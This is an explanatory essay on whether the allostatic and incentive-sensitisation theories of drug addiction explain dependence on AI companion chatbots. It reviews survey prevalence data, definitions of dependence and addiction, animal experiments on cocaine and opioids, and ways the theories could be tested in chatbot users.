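# Do addiction models explain dependence on AI companion chatbots?

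## What AI companions are and what addiction means

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, emotional support or romance. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but many people use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Some users come to rely on these chatbots and suffer when they lose them, and researchers have compared this reliance to addiction. The comparison seems most apt for engagement-optimised products, which companies train or design to get people to use them longer, more often or more loyally.

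Calling something "addictive" implies that repeated use changes the user over time, and that the change drives further use. Two theories from drug research describe how this could happen. In the allostatic model, repeated reward lowers a person's emotional baseline (how they feel between episodes of use), so they need more of the reward to feel normal. In incentive-sensitisation theory, a person can come to want the reward more without liking it more. Both theories describe what changes, in what order and why, so researchers can test them in people who talk to chatbots for weeks or months.

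The answer affects how people should respond to dependence. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes bills before the US Congress that would add design features encouraging users to take breaks and would bar minors from AI companions. A long enough break should let a user's mood recover if the conversations are lowering it, but if the user was already lonely and has nobody else to talk to, a break brings the loneliness back.

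### Dedicated companions and general-purpose assistants

Chatbots date from 1966, when ELIZA was released. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords in the user's typing to scripted replies, and it became repetitive or incoherent when the user typed something the script didn't cover. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then usually adjust the model with human feedback, rewarding it for the kinds of replies people prefer. These chatbots can talk about almost anything at any hour.

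Replika and Character.AI are two of the best-known AI companion products. Replika's makers offer it to anyone who wants a friend without judgment or drama, and users can choose their type of relationship with it. It has millions of monthly users, and in 2022 about half of its users had a romantic relationship with the chatbot. Character.AI offers conversations with customisable characters and had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025. By July of that year, people had downloaded companion apps 220 million times, according to figures collected by the Congressional Research Service, though some may have used the apps only once.

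People can use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as companions, even though their developers did not design them mainly for friendship. This is possible because the chatbots reply in a conversational tone and can draw on what a user told them earlier, and many do not avoid emotional or intimate subjects.

Legislators have proposed different definitions of a companion chatbot. The CHAT Act would define it by its "primary purpose" of simulating friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic talk, which seems to exclude ChatGPT. The GUARD Act's definition is based on behaviour, so a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship with the user could qualify however its maker markets it. Neither test is quite right for a question about dependence, which develops in the person. How that person uses the chatbot matters more, so a general-purpose assistant is an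 AI companion whenever somebody uses it as one.

### How many people use them

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, surveyed 2,028 people in a sample matched to the census. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. The daily users, who matter most for any theory of addiction, were about 80 people.

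Most people who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes seem to use general-purpose products. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University survey of American adults. Among respondents who used chatbots for these purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, 64% Gemini and 8% Character.AI. The question covered every kind of use, so we can't tell which products they used for these purposes. But at most 8% of them could have used Character.AI this way in those six months, so findings about users of one dedicated app may not apply to everyone else.

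Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked about AI companions in the narrower sense, giving Replika and Character.AI as examples. They found that 20.2% had tried one. Of those, nearly a third had done so only once or twice, and 7.6% used one daily, or about 1.5% of everyone surveyed.

Even that figure is probably too high for the whole country. Enock and Margetts recruited through an online panel, and 92.7% of their respondents had used a large language model. The communications regulator Ofcom questioned 7,533 people that autumn, some of them face to face. Its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that only 54% of adults used AI tools. Of those users, 12% used the tools for conversation, which is between 6% and 7% of all adults.

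American estimates diverge even more, because the surveys counted different things. The Elon survey classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". In the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of adults had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Elon's definition included anyone who had used a chatbot to amuse themselves, which was the most common of the listed uses, at 66% of the group. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI for company when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

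Estimates for young people also vary. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% of whom used chatbots for mental health support. The surveys covered different ages and countries, but they also asked different questions, and few teenagers would describe a chat about a bad day as mental health support.

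A third of a population may have sought company from a chatbot at some point, but a few in every hundred adults appear to do so regularly. None of these surveys measured addiction.

### The vocabulary of addiction

People often use several of the following terms interchangeably, but the things they describe can occur separately. The two theories also make different claims about each.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
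|---|---|---|
| Dependence | A state in which a person relies on something and suffers when it is unavailable; it need not be harmful | A short-sighted driver who has left their glasses at home |
| Addiction | Use that a person cannot control and continues despite serious harm | A gambler who has sworn to stop and then bets the rent |
| Tolerance | A weaker effect from the same amount after repeated use | The evening coffee that once kept someone awake and no longer does |
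| Escalation | A rise over time in the amount a person chooses to use | One cup a day in January, four by December |
| Withdrawal | Distress or bodily symptoms that repeated use causes to appear when use stops | The headache on the first morning without coffee |
| Craving | A strong, felt desire for something, often set off by a cue | A former smoker who smells tobacco outside a pub |
| Positive reinforcement | Repeating an act because it brings something pleasant | Retelling a joke that got a laugh |
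| Negative reinforcement | Repeating an act because it removes something unpleasant | Reaching for the painkiller that worked last time |

Tolerance is easy to confuse with escalation, which is a rise in use whatever the cause. A coffee drinker may go from one cup to four because each cup has less effect, which is tolerance, or because their new job has a free coffee machine. Similarly, we can't infer tolerance just because someone spends more hours with a chatbot.

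The word "causes" in the definition of withdrawal also matters because people can feel wretched after losing a chatbot for different reasons. They may be in withdrawal, they may feel as they did before they started using it, or they may miss something they had grown fond of. Only in withdrawal has repeated use produced a new reaction that appears when use stops.

Negative reinforcement strengthens a behavior by removing something unpleasant, so it is different from punishment. A person who opens a companion app because the conversation is fun is responding to positive reinforcement, while one who opens it to feel less lonely is responding to negative reinforcement. Negative reinforcement is important in addiction research because a habit that began with pleasure can turn into one that keeps discomfort away. But loneliness has many causes, and using a chatbot to relieve it is evidence of addiction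 only if the chatbot contributed to the loneliness.

### Heavy use, attachment, dependence and addiction

Heavy use means using a chatbot a lot. A novelist who spends six hours a day testing dialogue on a chatbot is a heavy user, but might switch to another product without missing the first. Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular person or thing, and it can exist with only ten minutes of use a day. Dependence adds suffering when that person or thing is unavailable, and addiction adds loss of control and serious harm.

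The Elon survey gives a rough idea of how much these can differ. Of its AI companion users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% expected to miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. These answers are only guesses, and missing something a lot still falls well short of addiction.

The psychiatrist Octavian Vasiliu, who reviewed the research on chatbot overuse, arranges the terms differently, as a pyramid, in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026). At the base is problematic use, meaning use that comes with distress or impaired functioning. Dependence is the next level and includes problematic use, and addiction is at the top. But Vasiliu also allows dependence to occur without any clear impairment, so a person who relies on a chatbot and functions well has no obvious place in the pyramid. It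 seems better to treat dependence and harm as separate questions.

Vasiliu also counts tolerance and withdrawal among the core criteria of addiction, and many clinicians would agree. But a theory of addiction should predict tolerance and withdrawal, and if the definition already includes them, that prediction is true by definition and can't test the theory. The table therefore uses a narrower definition that requires only lost control and serious harm.

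One case from the same review shows how hard it is to classify people. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression, but no earlier addictive tendencies, had ChatGPT play a woman modelled on an idol he admired. He went on to create five virtual lovers, all based on her, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he reported considerable stress. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters and dropped the romantic themes. He gradually improved over the next ten days.

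There was harm here, and probably attachment. Addiction is much less clear, because he changed the pattern fairly quickly once he tried. He never gave up the chatbot, so we cannot know from this case whether he would have gone through withdrawal.

### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

Psychiatrists work mainly from two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM, now in a revised fifth edition (DSM-5-TR), and the World Health Organization's ICD, now in its eleventh (ICD-11). Both cover addictions that involve a behaviour rather than a drug, but they list very few. DSM-5-TR includes gambling disorder as a diagnosis and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs further study. ICD-11 includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder as diagnoses.

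Neither manual contains a diagnosis for any kind of chatbot use, as Vasiliu confirmed in May 2026. That is only weak evidence that no such disorder exists, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, after both manuals had come into use, and researchers have barely begun to gather the evidence a new diagnosis would need.

Clinicians also cannot simply extend the gaming disorder diagnosis to cover companions. Games and companions share some features, such as daily streaks and regular prompts to return. But gaming disorder, in Vasiliu's account, centres on achievement, competition and mastery, while people are drawn to chatbots by emotional connection and validation. An older problem is that current diagnostic methods often fail to separate people whose internet use is itself the disorder from people whose internet use results from depression, anxiety or trauma.

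### Two ways for a model to fit

A theory of addiction can fit chatbot use by describing its symptoms. Users report cravings, failed attempts to cut down and distress when the service disappears, and a symptom checklist written for gambling or gaming can be reworded for chatbots. This kind of fit is easy to achieve. People who have just fallen in love would also score fairly high on such a checklist, because they think about one person all day, sleep badly, neglect their friends and are miserable when apart from that person.

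A theory can also fit by predicting the order in which symptoms appear, how long each takes and what causes it. Suppose two people each spend three hours a day with a companion, feel low most evenings and become anxious when the service goes down. One was content a year ago, and her mood sank as her hours rose. The other lost his wife, was low for months before he downloaded the app, and has stayed about as low since. They score the same on the checklist, but the allostatic model fits only the woman, and we shouldn't expect the same treatment to help both.

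Addiction models need to meet the second kind of fit, because we can predict what would happen if people used these products less, or if companies built them differently, only with a theory that gets the causes right. This fit is also much harder to test. Most existing studies are cross-sectional, which means they survey each person only once, so they cannot establish whether the low mood or the chatbot use came first. To test the order, researchers need to measure the same people repeatedly or, better, run an experiment that assigns some people to use the chatbot and others not to.

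## How the allostatic model explains escalating drug use

The allostatic model grew out of a 1970s theory that a strong pleasure sets off an unpleasant reaction, which gets stronger with repetition. Neuroscientists later added that frequent drug use can keep this reaction from fading completely, and proposed brain changes that could be responsible.

### An opposing reaction that grows with use

In *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, the psychologists Solomon and Corbit (1974) noticed that many strong feelings follow the same course. When something pleasant starts, the feeling peaks quickly and then settles at a lower level. When it stops, people feel bad for a while before returning to normal. Unpleasant experiences follow the reverse course. Novice parachutists are often terrified during the jump and look stunned after landing, while experienced ones are merely tense or eager during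 the jump and can feel elated for hours afterwards.

Solomon and Corbit explained this with two processes. The a-process is the direct reaction to whatever caused the feeling, and it starts and stops almost as soon as the cause does. It triggers an opponent process, the b-process, which produces the opposite feeling and builds and fades slowly. What a person feels at any moment is a minus b. Pleasure peaks at first, when b is close to zero, and declines as b grows. When the cause disappears, a drops to zero but b remains, so the person feels bad until b fades.

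Repetition strengthens the b-process and disuse weakens it, while the a-process stays about the same. Solomon and Corbit supported this with experiments in which researchers repeatedly gave dogs electric shocks. During the first few shocks, some dogs' heart rates rose by 150 beats per minute. When the shock ended, the rate often fell 20 to 30 beats below normal and recovered within a minute. After several sessions, the shocks hardly raised the heart rate, but the drop afterwards sometimes exceeded 50 beats and could take two to five minutes to wear off.

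Early doses of opiates bring a rush and then a milder euphoria, followed by withdrawal and craving. After several weeks of repeated doses, the rush is gone and the drug only makes the user feel normal, while withdrawal is much worse and can last for months. The strengthened b-process explains both tolerance and withdrawal, because it cancels more of the pleasure while the drug is working and is all that remains once the drug wears off. Taking the same drug again is the quickest way to get rid of the b-process, although Solomon and Corbit admitted they didn't know why. Each new dose strengthens it further, so the user needs larger doses.

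Solomon and Corbit applied their theory to love and to ducklings' attachments as well as to drugs, but they didn't expect every pleasure to become an addiction. In one of their examples, a laboratory dog eats a single M&M, then tenses up and stares at the experimenter's hand, but loses interest within 15 to 30 seconds. The b-process has gone away without another sweet. People find it hard to stop eating peanuts for a similar reason, and the craving passes if something interrupts them for long enough.

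Many chatbot users probably know the urge to send just one more message, which is like wanting another peanut after eating one. By Solomon and Corbit's reasoning, that urge would lead to a lasting cycle of addiction only if the user still felt bad long after closing the app and had learned that another conversation brought relief.

Solomon and Corbit also thought people could learn to associate the b-process with particular situations. Being short of money, for example, might set off craving in a drug user who has often gone without the drug for that reason. Incentive-sensitisation theory also predicts that cues will trigger craving, so finding such cravings in chatbot users would not show which theory is right.

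### From a return to baseline to a lowered baseline

Solomon and Corbit theorised that the b-process eventually fades if the person stops taking the drug, but they suspected that in opiate users it might never fade completely. Koob and Le Moal made incomplete recovery central to their account of addiction in *Drug Addiction, Dysregulation of Reward, and Allostasis* (2001).

Koob and Le Moal took the idea of allostasis from research on stress and disease. In homeostasis, the body corrects any departure from a fixed level, as it does with temperature, whereas in allostasis it copes with a lasting demand by changing the level itself. *Addiction and the Brain Antireward System* (Koob and Le Moal, 2008) gives the example of a person under constant strain, whose permanently high blood pressure meets the demand but is unhealthy. The body can make such adjustments quickly because it anticipates demands,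 but the adjustments can persist if it has too little time to switch them off.

Koob and Le Moal argued that frequent drug use lowers the operating level of the brain's reward system. If a user waits long enough between doses, the b-process fades and the next dose feels much like the last one. If the user takes the drug again too soon, the new b-process adds to what is left of the old one, and each dose starts from a slightly lower point than the one before. Koob and Le Moal illustrated this hypothesis with a curve that steps downwards. The curve doesn't plot anyone's measured mood, and they noted that it exaggerates the changes and squeezes them into a short time.

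Koob and Le Moal's 2008 version of the model also covers what happens after the user quits. The baseline rises from its lowest point in withdrawal but stays somewhat below its level before the person first took the drug. Critics argue that withdrawal does not drive addiction because people can relapse months or years after quitting, and Koob and Le Moal use the lasting deficit to explain these relapses. But a deficit that can persist for years is hard to test, because if a former user still feels low after a year, the drug may have caused it or the person may have felt that way before they started.

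### Weaker reward circuits and recruited stress circuits

Koob and Le Moal proposed that two changes in the brain lower the baseline. One is that the reward circuits themselves respond less. During withdrawal, animals have less activity in the brain systems that use dopamine and the body's own opioids, which contribute to the rewarding effects of drugs. Brain scans also show that people with addictions have fewer D2 dopamine receptors, which fits this proposal.

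The other change is that overusing the reward circuits activates the brain's stress circuits. Koob and Le Moal call these "antireward" systems, and two of the chemicals involved are corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) and dynorphin. CRF controls hormonal and behavioural responses to stress. During withdrawal from all major drugs of abuse, its levels rise in and around the amygdala, a region involved in fear and anxiety. Rats withdrawing from alcohol become anxious and drink more, and drugs that block CRF reduce both the anxiety and the drinking.

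Koob (2013), in *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, describes how a drug could undermine its own effect. The drug raises dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward circuitry, and the dopamine switches on the gene for dynorphin. Dynorphin is one of the body's own opioids, but it makes people and animals feel worse, and it also seems to reduce the release of dopamine. A user who takes the drug often enough would therefore have less dopamine between doses than before they started taking it.

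Together, these changes would leave the user with more anxiety and less pleasure from everything else, and the reason for taking the drug would shift from positive to negative reinforcement. Koob and Le Moal compare this to a shift from something like kleptomania to something like obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with kleptomania feel a growing tension before they steal and pleasure or relief when they do it, while people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat an action to relieve their anxiety.

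Like Vasiliu, Koob and Le Moal include withdrawal in their definition of addiction, so finding withdrawal in people with addictions does little to support the model. Evidence that the baseline falls before use rises would support it better.

### Rats with one or six hours of cocaine a day

Until 1998, researchers who let rats give themselves cocaine usually allowed them no more than three hours a day, and the rats took about the same amount each day. That year, Serge Ahmed and George Koob published an experiment that compared 12 rats that had one hour a day with 12 that had six. The one-hour rats' intake stayed flat over 22 daily sessions, while the six-hour rats were taking significantly more by the fifth session and their intake continued to rise.

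Rats that had escalated their cocaine use took almost twice as much as short-access rats at every dose tested, Koob reports in his 2013 review. They also worked harder for each dose, and in other experiments rats with extended access kept seeking cocaine despite punishment. These behaviors make rats with extended access a better model of addiction than rats that simply take a lot. Researchers have since found escalation with heroin, methamphetamine, nicotine and alcohol.

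In 2002, Ahmed and three colleagues measured something closer to mood than drug intake, because rising intake doesn't show that the baseline has fallen. They used rats with electrodes in the brain's reward circuitry. These rats will work for small pulses of current, and the weakest current a rat will work for is its reward threshold. All drugs of abuse lower this threshold at first, so that even a weak pulse is rewarding, and withdrawal raises it. A high threshold suggests the rat gets less out of rewards in general.

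The researchers measured thresholds three hours after each cocaine session and again 17 to 22 hours after it. In rats with six hours of access, the threshold rose after each session and did not come back down before the next one, so it climbed from day to day. It did not climb in rats with one hour of access or in rats that received no cocaine. The threshold rose before cocaine intake did, and the two increases were highly correlated. Experiments with heroin and methamphetamine gave similar results.

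This is good evidence for the model because the changes came in the order it predicts. It doesn't prove that the higher thresholds caused the rats to take more, since something else could have raised both. Experiments with CRF blockers test the cause more directly. If stress circuits drive the extra use, blocking CRF should reduce it and leave ordinary use alone. With alcohol, a CRF blocker reduced drinking only in dependent rats. Koob reports the same selective effect for cocaine, but in the cocaine data in his review, the blocker reduced intake in both the short-access and the long-access rats. Blocking CRF may therefore reduce some cocaine use unrelated to a lowered baseline.

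The six-hour rats had 18 hours to recover between sessions, while the one-hour rats had 23, so it is also unclear whether the six-hour rats escalated because they had taken more cocaine or because they had less time to recover. In a nicotine experiment, rats given the drug in 21-hour sessions increased their intake when they had breaks of 24 or 48 hours between sessions, but not when they had sessions every day. If breaks let the baseline recover, we would expect the opposite.

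One possible explanation is that the breaks were long enough to put the rats into withdrawal but too short for them to recover. Consistent with this, a CRF blocker prevented the increase in nicotine use that followed abstinence. Under this model, then, a short break may not help, because it could leave the user feeling at their worst just when the drug becomes available again.

### Why tolerance need not mean endless escalation

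Ahmed and Koob turned the allostatic account into a mathematical model in 2005. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* (Levy, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains its main parts. Cocaine lowers a simulated rat's reward threshold, which rises again as the drug leaves the brain. The difference between the current threshold and a target level determines when the rat takes another dose. If the threshold without cocaine is higher, the rat takes more of the drug to bring it down to the target.

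The 2005 model reproduced how real rats take cocaine, including the higher intake at every dose after escalation. But Ahmed and Koob represented the changes in the brain with constants they chose, so the model can predict how a rat with a worse baseline should behave, but not how the baseline gets worse over weeks of use. Levy and colleagues let these quantities change over time and applied the model to human smokers. They had no human measurements for most of the 21 time-varying processes in their version, so it is better for generating hypotheses than for testing them.

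A much simpler calculation is enough to show how a falling baseline could feed on itself. It is only an illustration and not the published model. Suppose that a person uses a drug once a day and that

Net feeling = A·d − B

where d is the dose in that session, A is the effect per unit of the drug and B is the strength of the opposing process. Some of B is still there at the next session, and the latest dose has added to it:

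B(next) = r·B + g·d

Here r is the share of B that survives until the next session, and g is how much each unit of the drug adds. If the user wants the same net feeling T every time, they have to take

d = (T + B)/A

Let A = 1, T = 10 and g = 0.1, with B starting at 0. The table compares a user who recovers fairly well between sessions (r = 0.8) with one who recovers slowly (r = 0.95).

| Session | Dose if r = 0.8 | Dose if r = 0.95 |
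|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 18.6 | 40.5 |
| 40 | 19.8 | 124.1 |

Both users develop tolerance, and their doses would be hard to tell apart for the first five sessions. But the first user's dose levels off at 20, while the second user's rises faster and faster. The equations put no limit on this increase, though in real life the second user would run out of money or overdose.

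Each unit of B in one session leads to r + g/A units in the next. A share r of it remains, and the user takes an extra 1/A of the drug to cancel it out, which adds g/A. If r + g/A is below 1, the dose settles at (T/A)(1 − r)/(1 − r − g/A). If it is above 1, the dose grows without limit. The sum is 0.9 for the first user and 1.05 for the second.

So tolerance alone doesn't make the dose rise forever. With the other numbers fixed, whether it does depends on how much the user recovers between sessions. If the slow recoverer used the drug only every third day, B would shrink by 5% on each day off, and the dose would level off at about 27.

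Escalation also depends on the user trying to keep getting the original feeling. Suppose the slow recoverer takes 10 units every session and never more. Their use doesn't escalate, but they develop severe tolerance. The net feeling during a session falls from 10 to about zero by the fifteenth session and eventually approaches −10.

Even a user whose dose has settled can be worse off than before. The fast recoverer still gets a net feeling of 10 from every session, as on the first day, but now starts each session at −10 instead of 0. Their records would show steady use and equally enjoyable sessions, so researchers would have to ask how they felt beforehand to detect the change. Because steady use doesn't rule out a lowered baseline, the allostatic model is hard to test with usage data alone.

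People probably also differ in how strongly they react to a drug and how quickly they recover, which might help explain why most people who try one never become addicted. Koob and Le Moal cite estimates that about 9% of people who have ever used marijuana meet the criteria for addiction to it, compared with 31% for tobacco. Twin and adoption studies attribute 40% to 60% of the variation in addiction to genes. If people differ similarly in how they respond to chatbots, the average user's mood could stay the same while a minority's steadily worsened.

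### How far the model extends beyond drugs

Koob and Le Moal have always thought their model might apply to more than drugs. In 2001 they described compulsive gambling and binge eating as similar cycles, and argued that addiction works through circuits that exist for natural rewards. If so, other activities that use those circuits heavily could in principle also become addictive.

In a short section on "nondrug addictions" in their 2008 review, Koob and Le Moal argue that compulsive gambling, shopping, eating, sexual behaviour and exercise all resemble the cycle of craving, bingeing and withdrawal found in drug addiction. They leave compulsive computer use out of this list, though they mention it a few sentences earlier as one of several conditions without an accepted diagnosis. They conclude cautiously that non-drug addictions "may be hypothesized to activate similar allostatic mechanisms".

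Koob and Le Moal had little biological evidence about compulsive eating and gambling. Some studies had found reduced D2 receptor activity in compulsive eaters and gamblers, and there were signs of impaired frontal cortex function in gamblers. Stress also seemed to affect relapse, as it does with drugs. But the behaviour may not have caused the reduced D2 activity. Koob and Le Moal reported in 2001 that rats that react strongly to new surroundings have fewer D2 receptors before they receive any drug, and are also more likely to start taking drugs. Compulsive gamblers may likewise have differed from other people before they started gambling.

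There is also reason to expect weaker effects from ordinary pleasures. Drugs of abuse make the brain release more dopamine than it normally would, and Koob (2015) suggests in *The dark side of emotion* that this surge eventually triggers the changes behind tolerance and withdrawal. A conversation may never produce a surge that large. In the worked example, g could be so small that B hardly builds up even in someone who talks to a chatbot every day. But a chatbot is available all day, while a drug user usually has to wait for the next dose, so a chatbot user may leave very little time for recovery.

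Researchers could test this by adapting the 2002 rat experiment to chatbot users and recording people's mood before each conversation over several weeks. If the allostatic model is right, the mood of people who escalate their use should start to fall before they spend more hours with the chatbot.

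## How wanting can grow without liking

In the allostatic model, people with an addiction keep taking a drug mainly because they feel bad without it. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed a different cause, which they called incentive sensitisation. They argued that repeated use can make the brain's dopamine systems react more strongly to a drug and to anything the user associates with it. The user then wants the drug more, even if they enjoy it no more than before and feel fine without it.

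Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, list the facts that made them look beyond pleasure and withdrawal to explain addiction. People become addicted to nicotine, which often gives little pleasure, and to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. Many also relapse months after they complete a detoxification programme and go home.

### Dopamine and the difference between wanting and liking

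In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge thought so too, until one of them ran experiments on rats' facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape at something bitter, so their faces give some idea of how much they like a taste.

The researchers used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region, the dorsal striatum. Afterwards the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did, a sign that they still liked it. The licking was not a fixed reflex, because the rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste and would then gape at it.

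Stimulating the dopamine systems made other rats pursue food more, without making them like it more. Similarly, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people want a reward but not how much they like it. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

This kind of wanting is a pull towards something, and people can feel it for things they have sincerely decided to give up. Sometimes they don't notice it. On one day of an experiment, cocaine users could press two buttons, one that delivered salt water and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too low to detectably affect their mood or heart. They called both buttons worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often, and many insisted that they had tried both equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but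 did not work for an actual placebo.

These users may have felt something too faint to report. Even so, behavior can reveal a desire that people don't describe, so researchers studying chatbot users need usage records as well as questionnaires.

### How repeated use makes wanting grow

Repeated use of a drug produces tolerance to some of its effects and sensitisation to others, meaning that those effects grow stronger. Researchers first studied sensitisation by measuring how much animals moved. After rats had repeatedly received amphetamine or cocaine, the same dose made them more active and released more dopamine than before. This seemed irrelevant to addiction while people believed that dopamine produced pleasure, because a sensitised user would then get more enjoyment from less of the drug. It became relevant once Robinson and Berridge had concluded that dopamine drives wanting.

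Their theory combines three findings. Repeated, intermittent drug use sensitises the dopamine systems of vulnerable people. This change can last for months or years after they stop using the drug. Because dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, they want the drug more and more, whether or not they still enjoy it.

Genes, hormones, past stress or trauma and the setting in which someone takes a drug affect how easily they become sensitised. Robinson and Berridge think most drug users never become sensitised. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. Many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties.

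Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that wanting grow faster than liking. Some critics have assumed that liking must also fall, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame because a graph in their 1993 paper showed it falling. The theory fits a ten-year study of drinkers, in which those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time while their liking stayed high and stable. The allostatic model could also explain stable liking, though, if these people drank more to make up for tolerance. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how much people enjoy a fixed amount of alcohol.

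Wanting can even grow for something that was never pleasant. Rats normally avoid an electrified rod after one or two shocks. When researchers used light to stimulate the amygdala each time a rat came across the rod, the rat kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the shocks remained unpleasant. The situation is artificial, and Robinson and Berridge suggest that only a few extreme human addictions may resemble it.

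### Cues, places and uncertain rewards

A sensitised dopamine system overreacts to cues but isn't overactive all the time. A person may therefore go for hours without thinking about a drug and then feel a sudden urge when they see or vividly imagine it. Stress, excitement and hunger can make the urge stronger. Cues also attract people's attention and make them move closer. Some drug users pick up pebbles that look like lumps of their drug. Heroin users whose attention is drawn more strongly to heroin cues are more likely to relapse within three months.

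Whether a cue triggers craving depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during a long flight but start to as the plane approaches its destination, presumably because they have learned that they can't smoke on board. Robinson and Berridge use the same idea to explain why some laboratory studies of drug users find weak responses to cues, since participants don't expect to be able to take cocaine in a brain scanner.

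If incentive sensitisation occurs in chatbot users, they could find cues especially hard to avoid. Someone who gives up drinking can stay away from pubs, but few people can stay away from their phone. Chatbot users would also have few places that they learn to associate with the chatbot being unavailable.

Uncertainty can make cues more attractive. Rats approach a cue more eagerly when it brings a reward half the time than when it always does. Experience with uncertain rewards also makes rats react more strongly to amphetamine and take more of it, much as earlier drug use does. Robinson and Berridge think this might be important in gambling. It may also apply to chatbots, because a user can't know whether the next reply will be dull or moving. But the uncertainty is milder than in a game where most bets lose, because the user gets a reply every time, even if it's dull.

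### Why binges and pauses sensitise more than steady use

The rats that escalated their cocaine use in Ahmed and Koob's experiments could take the drug for six hours without interruption. More recent experiments use an intermittent schedule, typically 5 minutes of access followed by 25 minutes without, repeated over several hours. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, compare the results. Rats on the intermittent schedule take much less cocaine in total than rats with continuous access, but their intake still escalates, and they work harder for the drug and are more prone to relapse.

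The likely reason is how the drug level in the brain changes. Continuous access keeps the level high, and the brain adapts through tolerance. When access is intermittent, the level repeatedly rises steeply and falls again, and these spikes seem to sensitise the dopamine system. Shortly after their last session, rats with long continuous access release less dopamine than normal, while rats with intermittent access release more.

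Long-access rats also showed sensitisation when researchers waited 30 days before testing them. Critics had once taken the low dopamine in these rats as evidence against the theory, but tolerance seems to hide sensitisation for a few days or weeks. This may help explain why craving for a drug often grows during the first month of abstinence, while withdrawal fades. Craving grows more after intermittent access to cocaine, according to *Dissociation Between Incubation of Cocaine Craving and Anxiety-Related Behaviors*.

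The results for opioids are less clear. In one fentanyl experiment, rats with six hours of continuous access were more motivated to get the drug a day after their last session, but soon returned to normal. Rats with intermittent access took less fentanyl and stayed more motivated for at least a week. But with heroin, rats on the intermittent schedule took more of the drug than rats with continuous access, even though it was available for only one hour out of six. Their stronger motivation could come from the spikes or from the larger amount.

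In that experiment, the continuous-access rats had to wait 20 seconds after each dose. When the researchers removed the wait, these rats also took heroin in rapid bursts and became as motivated as the intermittent group. So bursts may matter more than the pauses between them, although the rats also took more heroin without the wait.

The two models therefore imply that different patterns of use are riskier. In the allostatic model, long sessions with little time to recover between them do the most damage. Under incentive sensitisation, someone who talks to a chatbot in short, intense bursts could be at greater risk than someone who chats steadily all day. That prediction assumes that a conversation can produce a spike at all.

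### The dispute over withdrawal

Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve withdrawal or other distress, but they deny that this is the main cause of addiction. If it were, they argue, relieving the distress would end the addiction. They again cite late relapses and cocaine's mild withdrawal. In one study of cocaine users, withdrawal symptoms were modest and brief, and the researchers found no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days.

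Researchers who favour the allostatic model reply that this objection treats withdrawal as a set of physical symptoms. *Neuroclinical Framework for the Role of Stress in Addiction* defines withdrawal as the low mood, anxiety and irritability people feel when they can't get a reward, and describes it as present in all drug and behavioural addictions. But the 28-day study measured mood as well as physical symptoms, so the broader definition doesn't fully answer the objection. The evidence on cocaine is mixed, because other studies have found anxiety, agitation and depression in people who stop using it, and have linked these states to relapse.

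Koob and Le Moal also accept that drugs and their cues set off craving. They distinguish this craving from a lingering state of anxiety and low mood, which they think makes cues much more powerful. In their account, a former user who relapses after seeing a syringe is partly trying to escape a low mood that never fully lifted.

Some evidence suggests that negative mood outlasts detoxification. *Re-evaluating our focus in addiction* describes people as most reactive to unpleasant things in the first days and weeks of abstinence. Their reactions then settle over weeks and months and may recover further over years, though some changes in the brain persist. In *Protracted abstinence in males with an opioid use disorder*, losses during a task activated a brain region involved in pain and negative emotion more strongly in patients who had injected heroin for longer. Heroin may have caused this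 difference, but men who already reacted badly to losses may also have used heroin for longer.

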